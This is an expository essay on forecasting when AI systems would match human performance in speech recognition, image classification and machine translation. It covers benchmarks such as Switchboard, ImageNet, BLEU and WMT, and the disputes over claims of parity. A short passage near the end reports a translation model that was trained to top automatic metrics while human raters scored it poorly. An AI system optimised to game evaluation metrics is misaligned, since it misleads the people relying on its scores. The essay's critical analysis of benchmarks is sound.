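Progress had slowed, but the chart was weak evidence that it had stopped. Fortner gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* also lists tests on telephone conversations in 2003 and 2004. The winning error rate in 2004 was 15.2%, or about 85% accuracy. From 2005 the series covered meetings instead, so it could not show any later improvement on telephone speech.

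There were also signs of progress in dictation. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a blog post that largely agreed with Fortner, described a man who read a poem to his computer in 2004 and got back lines such as "it tries to oven". In 2008, after five minutes of training on his voice, the software got all but two words right. This example covers only one speaker and one poem, but it is inconsistent with the claim that nothing had improved since 2001.

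Fortner attributed the plateau to machines' inability to understand meaning. People had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but he thought it would have to wait for artificial intelligence. An experiment in Lippmann's review gave some reason to doubt this. Listeners heard nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and got only 2% of the inserted words wrong. The best machine had an error rate of 17% on a vocabulary of similar size when it could not use grammar to guess the next word. The listeners had no meaning to guide them either, so machines could improve a great deal just by identifying sounds more accurately.

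### Neural networks and the Switchboard results

The next large gains did come from better recognition of sounds. Earlier systems used statistical models called Gaussian mixtures to work out which speech sounds a recording contained. After 2011, researchers replaced these with deep neural networks, and later also used neural networks to judge which word sequences were likely. Xiong and colleagues noted that the basic network designs had long been known but had only recently become the best models for speech.

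*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error rate on the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test fell from 14% to 8.0%, then to 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years. Google's own figures for its system fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017, according to VentureBeat (2019), but the company announced no further improvement at its 2018 and 2019 conferences. A forecast that extended the flat part of NIST's chart would have been badly wrong within about five years.

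The gains also departed from Moore's trend line in the way he had said they would have to. Saon and colleagues, who worked mainly at IBM, trained their system on just under 2,000 hours of speech, about as much as a three-year-old has heard by Moore's estimates. Extrapolating from the later points of the supervised series gives an error rate of about 12% on broadcast news with that much training. IBM's system reached 5.5% on Switchboard. The two tasks are not directly comparable, but the improvement is more impressive because Switchboard consists of conversation, which had always been harder for machines than broadcasts.

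In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would reach parity with humans in the next three years, according to a timeline in Moore, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Nine months later, Huang was one of the researchers who announced with Xiong that Microsoft had done it. IBM then ran its own test of human transcribers and disagreed:

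| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's other two transcribers | 5.2% and 5.6% | 7.6% and 7.8% |

CallHome consists of telephone calls between friends and family, who speak more casually than the strangers on Switchboard.

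Microsoft measured ordinary professional work by adding the test recordings to a weekly batch for its usual transcription company, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. IBM wanted to know how well people could do, so its contractor picked three transcribers with good records, who spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a senior colleague then checked their work. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers also knew they were taking part in an experiment.

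Before Microsoft's test, researchers usually quoted a human error rate of 4% for Switchboard, the figure in Lippmann's table. Neither company had reached parity by that standard. Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" but could not find its source.

On Switchboard, the dispute concerns very small differences. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points amounts to about 21 words. IBM's system had an error rate 0.4 points higher than its best transcriber's but narrowly beat another transcriber, whose rate was 5.6%. A machine at this level is within the range of careful professionals, so whether it has reached "parity" depends on which professional it is compared with. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), accepted that the human error rate was not fixed.

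On CallHome, however, IBM's system had an error rate at least 2.5 percentage points higher than each of the company's transcribers, and Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream". Microsoft's claim of parity on CallHome depends on the company measuring a much higher human error rate than IBM did. Most of that difference seems to come from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

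Switchboard scores also overstated how well systems recognised speech in general. Of the 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, so a system could learn their voices in advance. Awni Hannun's *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) objected that the test used native English speakers, and that a recogniser should work for all people all of the time. A forecast of human parity could therefore have been right about Switchboard in 2016 but wrong about calls between relatives.

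### Systems trained on centuries of speech

Developers eventually collected speech on the scale that Moore had thought impractical. In January 2025, the University of Zurich publicised an experiment that compared people with Whisper, a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI. One version was trained on about 75 years of speech and another on more than 500 years, or about 660,000 and 4.4 million hours of continuous audio. Both figures fall within Moore's range of 600,000 to 10 million hours.

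*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native speakers of British English with Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 on speech in difficult listening conditions. The Whisper version trained on more than 500 years of speech did better than the listeners in most kinds of noise and equalled them in noise recorded in a pub.

This does not count as a successful forecast, because Moore estimated the hours needed for zero errors, and Whisper still makes errors. He also extended results from older methods on broadcast news, whereas Whisper is a neural network trained on speech in many languages. IBM's results showed that a neural network trained on about 2,000 hours of speech could come close to human transcribers on a familiar kind of speech. Whisper's additional training speech may have helped more with handling unfamiliar voices and noise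 than with lowering the error rate on any one benchmark.

Moore's comparison with human learning has proved more accurate. He estimated that machines would need 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as a person. The two versions of Whisper were trained on about 66 and 440 times the 10,000 hours he gave for a ten-year-old.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The gap that Lippmann measured has largely closed for clean English recordings. In 2026, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reported that models such as Whisper had narrowed it for clean speech, but that people still did better in noisy or unpredictable conditions. Echoes alone raised Whisper's error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on model size. Patman and Chodroff's results are more favourable to machines, but they cover only native listeners and a few kinds of noise.

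Speech recognisers compare less favourably with people when speakers have accents. One experiment summarised in the same 2026 paper compared people with four recognisers on English spoken by second-language speakers against background noise. Only the large version of Whisper matched or beat the human listeners, and only when the noise was fairly quiet. Error rates in other languages also vary widely. On noisy recordings of Telugu, an Indian language, *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models* found error rates of 14.0% for a small version of Whisper and 19.6% for a version of wav2vec.

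The kind of error has changed as well. According to the University of Zurich, in the hardest conditions people tended to write fragments of what they had heard, and wav2vec often produced gibberish. Whisper was more likely to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gaps with wrong information. Readers are less likely to notice this than gibberish, but word error rate does not penalise it any more heavily.

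There is less evidence about long conversations. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 systems on 11 speech datasets. It noted that most evaluations still used short English recordings, and added separate tests for long recordings and other languages. In English, systems that use a large language model to write out the text had the lowest average error rates but were slower than other designs.

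## Image recognition error rates before and after 2012

Neural networks broke the trend in image recognition in 2012, at about the time they began to lower error rates on telephone speech. The break is easier to study in images because the ImageNet contest covers the years before and after it. A forecaster who extended the contest's first two results would have expected machines to match the usual human error rate in about 2020 or 2029, but they matched it in 2015.

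### The slow years on PASCAL VOC

The leading contest before ImageNet was PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC), which began in 2005 and ended in 2012. It covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and potted plants. In the detection task, a system had to draw a box around every object and name it. The organisers scored systems on each kind of object by average precision, which is high only if a system finds most of the objects with few false alarms. A perfect system scores 100%.

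*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, compares four years of entries on the same images, which was possible because each year's test from 2009 onwards included the previous years' images. In the classification task, where a system only had to decide whether an object was present, the best score rose for every kind of object between 2009 and 2012, though not in every year. The trend in detection was weaker. Some of the gain may have come from extra training data, since the number of labelled images grew from about 7,100 to 11,500.

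Progress in object detection was slow from 2010 to 2012, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to successful methods. The winner of the 2012 detection contest averaged about 41% across the 20 kinds of object. Someone who followed only this contest had little reason to expect a sudden improvement.

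### The ImageNet results

ImageNet was much larger, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Paid online workers voted on whether each image showed a given object. Teams received the training labels, but from 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret. Each team submitted its guesses for 100,000 test images, and the organisers' server calculated the top-5 error.

The table gives the winning error rates alongside two projections based on the first two results. The rates for 2010 to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and those for later years come from ImageNet's results page and the ImageNet workshop slides. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, by the organisers Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), has a chart of the same eight figures, rounded.

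| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Straight line | Constant percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 43% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 11.4% | 15.1% |

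### What two results could support

The straight line falls by 2.4 points a year and reaches the human figure of 5.1% in about 2020. The other curve falls by 8.5% of its value each year and reaches that figure in about 2029. Microsoft announced an error rate below 5.1% in February 2015 (Eckel, 2015, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*), and that year's contest winner had a rate well below 5.1%.

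A line through two points always fits them exactly, so the points can't be used to estimate the line's error. A small change in either point also greatly changes the projected date. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, the straight line would have reached 5.1% in about 2017, and if it had been one point higher, in about 2026. If error is instead assumed to fall by a constant percentage each year, the same change gives a range from 2023 to 2044.

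A one-point shift would not have been surprising. The contest had 35 entries in 2010 and 15 in 2011. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that had no clear object to locate. They considered the results comparable because the size of the task had stayed the same, but they could not rule out that the new categories were slightly easier or harder.

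The forecast also depends on whose results are used. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox's European research centre, had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%. Extrapolating that team's two results to 5.1% gives 2014 if the error falls by the same amount each year, and 2017 if it falls by the same percentage. The correct year lies between them, but a forecast this close would have been luck. The team's error rose to 27.1% in 2012, when the categories had changed again, and the programs that reached 5.1% used a different method.

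### AlexNet

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The next best entry had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress in 2012.

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 described small patches of each image using hand-designed formulas, then learned to sort the descriptions into categories. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layers of small filters. Training on the labelled images adjusts the filters, so the network learns which patterns to look for.

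If the error had kept falling in a straight line, it would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2015, so AlexNet was roughly three years early. If the error had instead kept falling by a constant percentage each year, AlexNet was about four years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also found no jump of more than ten years with any of three ways of scaling the error. The earlier trend rests on two points, so the size of the jump is as uncertain as the forecast was.

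The change in the rate of progress mattered more for the date of parity. Errors fell by 29% to 46% in each of the next three years, compared with 9% in 2011. Almost every team had switched to convolutional networks by 2014, and the number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 157 in 2015. A forecaster who discarded the older results and extrapolated the percentage fall between 2012 and 2013 would have predicted parity in mid-2015. This forecast also used only two points, so some of its accuracy was luck, but the field's change of method was a good reason to discard the older results.

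At the contest's 2012 workshop, researchers disagreed about how far AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC. Girshick and colleagues settled the question the following year with a program that picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and ran a convolutional network on each. PASCAL had too few images to train such a network, so they trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on PASCAL.

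On the 2010 PASCAL test, the program scored 50.2%, or 53.7% with an extra step that corrected the boxes. An older system that picked out regions the same way had scored 35.1%, so most of the improvement came from better recognition of what the regions contained. The previous best score was 40.4%.

### Warnings outside the curve

The 2010 and 2011 results showed no sign of a coming break in the trend, but there was relevant evidence elsewhere. Researchers had used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s before other methods displaced them. Yann LeCun, who developed early versions, recalled in *Helping robots see the big picture* that "we just did not have the computers that we needed", and there was also too little data.

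Both obstacles were shrinking by 2011. ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled images, compared with fewer than 20,000 in PASCAL's 2010 collection. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, by the late 2000s Hinton's students had begun training neural networks on GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations at once. Their first successes came in speech recognition.

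A forecaster who knew all this had grounds to take the possibility of a sudden improvement seriously and to give a wider range of dates, but not enough information to predict an error of 16.4% in 2012. The signs also look clearer in hindsight, because few people remember the old methods that still failed with faster computers and more data.

### Karpathy's essay on scene understanding

An informed observer could still be pessimistic about computer vision after AlexNet's win. On October 22, 2012, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at Stanford, published *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, in which he judged that "we are really, really far away". He discussed a photograph of President Obama playfully pressing his toe on a scale while a colleague weighs himself. To see why this is funny, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, recognise Obama, and understand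 that his foot is raising the reading.

The 2015 results did not prove Karpathy wrong, because he gave no date and was writing about understanding a scene, whereas ImageNet tested only whether a program could name an object. After machines had passed the human figure, Piekniewski (2016) tested ImageNet-trained networks on videos he had taken in the street and in corridors. In *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, he argued that vision was far from solved.

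Writers still use Karpathy's essay to judge progress, as Eversberg (2024) did in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. Current AI models can explain photographs of this kind, but nobody could have predicted from ImageNet scores when they would be able to.

### The human figure

The human error rate of 5.1% also came from Karpathy, who described it in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014). He built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. After practising on 500 images, he labelled 1,500 from the test set at an average of about one a minute, or about 25 hours of work.

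For a sample of that size, the 95% range around Karpathy's 5.1% error rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% of February 2015 falls inside it, so that result alone is weak evidence that a machine had beaten him. The contest later that year gave much stronger evidence, because the winner's 3.57% is below the range and four other teams also had errors under 5.1%. The 2014 winner's error was above the range. Therefore, 2015 is a sound date for when machines reached Karpathy's level.

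It is less reliable as a date for human parity in general. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. The 2013 contest winner had a lower error rate. Nearly half of this annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list, so the human threshold depends partly on how long someone has studied the categories. Two people are also too few to show how much careful annotators differ.

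The "optimistic" human figure of 2.4% is even less reliable. It comes from five images out of 204 that both people got wrong, and the organisers judged two of the five to be incorrectly labelled. Leaving those two out lowers the figure to about 1.5%. No contest winner reached that level, but three images are too few to establish when programs matched human accuracy.

Machines crossed the human range quickly by any of the measured standards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* found that AlexNet was the first entry to beat its benchmark for beginners. Machines therefore took about three years to go from that level to Karpathy's, but more than 30 to go from beginner to champion in Go.

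GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, and Karpathy also made different kinds of mistakes, despite their similar error rates. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. None of Karpathy's mistakes happened because an object was small. More than a third of his mistakes came from fine distinctions between breeds or species, compared with only 7% of GoogLeNet's.

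### Results on a fresh test set

By 2018 researchers had spent years adjusting their programs to score well on the same ImageNet images, mostly a public set whose labels they could see. Some of the apparent progress might therefore have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting 10,000 new images. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo website, a similar upload period and the same instructions to paid workers.

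They then ran programs from the previous decade on both sets, counting only each program's first guess. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and chance could account for only about one point of that. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the program that did best on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

If years of adjustment had inflated the scores, the newest programs should have lost the most, because they came after the most adjustment. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

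New accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For each point that programs gained on the original images, they gained 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the programs scored nearly as high as they had on the original ones.

These results support the direction of the trend but cast doubt on its level. The improvement since AlexNet was real, but a slight difference in how workers selected the images raised error rates by as much as years of progress had lowered them. With five guesses allowed, the best program's error rose from about 4% to 10%, which falls between the winning error rates of 2013 and 2014. A trend line through scores on the new images would have crossed the human error rate of 5.1% years later. But people might also make more mistakes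 on harder images, so a fair comparison needs a human score on the same set.

### Saturation

Label mistakes mattered more as error rates fell. The organisers checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or about 0.3%. That hardly affected AlexNet's 16.4% error rate, but it could account for up to about 15% of the 2017 winner's remaining errors. The top four teams that year had error rates of 2.25%, 2.48%, 2.74% and 2.96%, so the gap between first and second was smaller than the estimated share of wrong labels.

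Pictures with several objects also had only one accepted label each, so a program could name other objects correctly and still be marked wrong. Such pictures accounted for about a quarter of GoogLeNet's errors in the 2014 comparison, so nobody knows exactly what the lowest meaningful error rate is.

The M Tank's *A Year in Computer Vision* (2017) concentrated on tasks other than ImageNet classification, because machines had probably surpassed even a group of trained people at it. Object detection still had room to improve. In ImageNet's detection contest, which used 200 kinds of object, the winning average precision rose from 23% in 2013 to 73% in 2017.

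The classification contest ended that year, and top-5 error is now too close to the minimum to measure progress among leading systems. ImageNet is still useful as a fixed target, as in studies of how much computation it takes to match AlexNet's accuracy.

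## Machine translation scores and forecasts of human-quality translation

Researchers predicted human-quality machine translation almost half a century before they had a standard score for translation quality. Their first forecasts relied on demonstrations, which showed that a program could translate something but not how fast programs were improving.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration and the ALPAC report

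On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, the linguist who led Georgetown's side, predicted that machines might be translating several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The demonstration gave no basis for predicting a date, because it was a single result and the developers had chosen sentences that suited the program's vocabulary and rules. It didn't show how often the program would fail on a text that someone else had picked, or how much harder the work would become with a dictionary of tens of thousands of words, many with several meanings.

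Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, argued in 1960 that high-quality translation without human help was not feasible at all. In his example, a child looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text then says, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program would need information about the usual sizes of things, along with countless other facts, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply them all. He was right that the programs of his time lacked this information, but language models trained on huge amounts of text now routinely resolve such ambiguities without anyone having to write the facts down for them.

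In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding fell sharply. The committee also found that machine-translated sentences from 1954 were easier to read than the output of newer programs. The newer programs had translated ordinary scientific text, so a chart of readability by year would have shown a decline caused by the harder material.

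ALPAC was too pessimistic about translating texts on narrow subjects. From 1977, a program called Météo translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. It could do this because the bulletins used a small vocabulary and repeated the same sentence patterns.

### Calculating BLEU for one sentence

BLEU, introduced in 2002, gave researchers a score they could recalculate cheaply after every change to a program. Suppose the human reference translation is "The committee will meet again on Friday morning" and the machine's output is "The committee will meet on the Friday". The first step is to count the word sequences they share:

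| Length of sequence | Number in the output | Number also in the reference | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 2 words | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 words | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The output contains "the" twice but the reference contains it only once, so the second "the" doesn't count as a match under a rule researchers call clipping. The geometric mean of the four proportions (the fourth root of their product) is about 0.455.

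The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is e^(1−8/7), or 0.867. Multiplying this penalty by the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions gives a BLEU score of 0.39.

A mistake that matters to the reader can lower the score only a little. "The committee will meet again on Monday morning" has the wrong day but scores 0.71, while "The panel reconvenes on Friday morning" has the right meaning but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the proportions, so a single sentence has little effect on the score.

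### Why a BLEU trend has no human threshold

If a second translator had written "The panel reconvenes on Friday morning", adding that version to the references would raise the same output's score from zero to perfect. BLEU therefore depends on how the reference translators happened to phrase the text, as well as on its difficulty.

Scores also depend on the target language. Finnish can express "in my house too" as one word, *talossanikin*, so a program that gets one ending wrong earns no credit for the phrase, while one wrong word in the English version still leaves credit for the other three. Chinese is written without spaces, so scores for translation into Chinese depend on the rule for dividing the text into words.

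In NIST's 2005 translation evaluation, Google had the top system for both main tasks, scoring 0.51 from Arabic to English and 0.35 from Chinese to English. Those scores alone were not enough to determine which system was closer to a human translator.

Even if a forecaster uses a fixed test set and calculates a human score on it, as Papineni and colleagues did, a machine could exceed that score and still translate worse than a human. Unusual phrases lose points even when they are better, so a program that always chooses the most common wording has an advantage over a human translator.

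BLEU remains better at comparing whole systems than at judging passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent, lists how well automatic measures agreed with human ratings in a large 2026 comparison. A version of BLEU scored 0.885 out of 1 for ranking systems and 0.566 for judging individual passages. The best scores from any measure were 0.924 for systems and 0.744 for passages.

Mistakes in the references can also change how systems rank. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine systems with clean references and then with references containing deliberate errors. Most kinds of error had little effect on the ranking. But swapping names in the references reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, a measure similar to BLEU that compares sequences of characters.

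### Human ratings at NIST and WMT

Because of these weaknesses, the main evaluations also used human judges. In NIST's tests, which began in the early 2000s, judges gave each translation two scores out of five, one for how much of the meaning it kept and one for how well it read.

The longest-running series is WMT, which started as a workshop in 2006 and is now an annual conference. Its organisers set new texts each year and changed the rating method several times. At first judges mostly marked or ranked translations, and later they scored each one from 0 to 100. Some of these judges knew only the language of the translation and compared each translation with a human reference translation. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), WMT last used such ratings in 2022 and now has professional translators compare each translation with the original.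 The same paper found that paid online workers tended to mark down human translations that departed from the reference and to favour literal machine translations.

A forecaster can't join WMT's annual scores into one curve because both the texts and the rating method changed. It is more useful to compare human and machine translations from the same year.

### Microsoft's parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators on WMT's 2017 news test. Their co-author Xuedong Huang had helped announce parity in speech recognition less than two years earlier.

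The test had about 2,000 sentences. Bilingual online workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and professional translations, and they found none. The machine translations also scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

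This definition makes parity easier to reach when the ratings are noisy, because random variation can hide a real difference. Showing raters one sentence at a time also hides some errors. A program that translates each sentence separately might give the same product three names in one article, and a rater who never sees those sentences together can't notice the inconsistency.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context with the same translations. They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, either sentence by sentence or for whole articles. Leaving out ties, the raters preferred the human version this often:

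| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 58% |
| Fluency | 62% | 69% |

For accuracy, the 46% was within the range of chance and the 58% was just outside it. The professionals preferred the human version's fluency even when judging single sentences, so context was not the only reason their verdict differed from Microsoft's.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018, Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the test's source texts. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English articles, so the systems were translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, and it may keep English word order. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts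 did, and separated human from machine translations more clearly.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), by several of the critics, advised using professional raters, whole documents and original source texts, and judging fluency as well as accuracy. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied similar standards to WMT's 2019 results, which had suggested that machines matched people in two language directions and beat them from English to German. The reassessment supported only parity, from English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals rated leading systems from WMT's 2020 contest and clearly preferred human translations, a preference the online workers' ratings had not shown.

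The dispute over Microsoft's system showed that a forecast of human parity in translation needs to specify the raters, the context they see and the origin of the text, since changing these reversed the result though the program stayed the same. The dispute didn't show that the system was poor.

### A forecast from editing time

Translated (2022), a translation company in Rome, measured how long professionals took to correct machine translations instead of using quality ratings. It announced that, at the current rate, correcting a machine translation would take no longer than correcting a colleague's work within several years. Unlike the dates speech researchers had given for automatic speech translation in surveys, this forecast was based on a measured trend.

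Translated called its measure "time to edit". MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* defines it as the total time a translator spends editing a passage divided by its number of words. The data came from the 136,000 highest-performing freelancers on Matecat, the company's editing software, and covered 2 billion sentences by Translated's count.

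The Next Web (2023) reported that the average editing time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds, in a line the company considered surprisingly straight. The threshold was 1 second, roughly the time top translators need to check and correct each word of another professional's translation. The article's forecast was that machines would reach it in around five years, or about 2028. MultiLingual's figure was about six years.

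The two published averages are enough to check the calculation. If the fall took seven years, from 2015 to 2022, it averaged 0.21 seconds a year, and at that rate the last second would take another 4.7 years, until about 2027. A curve that falls by a constant percentage each year passes through the same two points but reaches 1 second in about 2031. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because it reaches zero in the early 2030s, and even a translator who changes nothing has to read the text, which takes a quarter of a second per word at 240 words a minute.

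The threshold has a clear advantage over a BLEU score because it comes from people doing the same job on human translations, so it allows for the corrections professionals make to each other's work. But the forecast assumes that the threshold will stay at 1 second. At the straight line's rate, moving it by 0.2 seconds shifts the forecast date by almost a year.

Editing time can also fall for reasons other than better translation. Editors may become faster with practice or better software, and the company's clients may send easier texts or more work in languages that machines translate well. Editors also spend no time correcting a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning if they miss the mistake. An average over many languages also can't be used to predict when machine translation will reach human quality in any particular one.

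Translated sells translation services that use its own software, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It presented the trend as progress towards a "singularity" in AI, arguing that many researchers consider solving translation equivalent to building general intelligence. Futurism objected that this was a bold conclusion to draw mainly from one number.

The projected date has not yet arrived, and outsiders cannot easily check time to edit because the records belong to the company. Results from WMT's 2026 test suggest that editing still improves a translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an automatic judge. Translations that people produced by editing a draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations written from scratch by people averaged 13.3, behind many machines. However, an automatic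 judge may be biased toward machine-like wording, and the researchers left the question to human raters.

### WMT results from 2024 to 2026

WMT's human ratings are a more direct test of whether machines translate as well as people. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that translation from English to Spanish was close to flawless and that speech was the hardest material to translate. In 7 of 11 language pairs, no other entry significantly beat the human translation.

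The WMT organisers chose harder texts for 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. This test met the main conditions that critics of Microsoft's claim had set, since professional translators rated the translations and the source texts were whole documents or long extracts originally written in the source language.

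For most pairs, the raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for the pairs that used this method and had a human translation:

| Language pair | Best machine | Human | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | −3.4 |
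| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 | 2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | 3.0 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | 4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 6.3 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 | 7.9 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 12.9 |

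In two other language pairs, a formula turned the marked errors into a score. Human translators did better than the machines from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two machines from English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated.

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each language pair had its own raters. A machine can also reach "parity" with a human translation when both are rated poorly. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best machine translation scored higher than the human one, but both scored below 10 out of 100. The four raters also agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.17, so the low scores may reflect problems with the ratings as well as the translations.

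The human translators were professionals, but they worked under constraints. On a podcast from the industry publication Slator, Tom Kocmi, who leads the WMT task, listed fatigue, time pressure and a ban on editing machine drafts, and called claims of human parity unreliable. According to the WMT25 findings, the translations also didn't go through the checks that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. A machine that beats these translators has therefore beaten ordinary professional work rather than the best human translation.

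Speech had the lowest scores of any text type, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. From English to Estonian, the best system averaged 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The fiction score is less impressive than it looks because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and raters who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that loses the author's style.

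The automatic scores would have misled a forecaster. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but human raters usually placed it lower. From English to Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on the automatic measures, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had trained it to score well on two measures of the kind used in the automatic ranking. Grace had warned about measures that developers aim at, and this is an extreme case.

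Older test sets also no longer separate good systems from better ones. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compared a new model from the Canadian company Cohere with other systems. Google Translate and Cohere's model scored 80.8 and 80.6 on an extended version of the 2024 test, but 68.2 and 83.6 on the 2026 test. The two tests used different automatic measures, which could explain part of the change. Kocmi worked on the model and also helps to run WMT.

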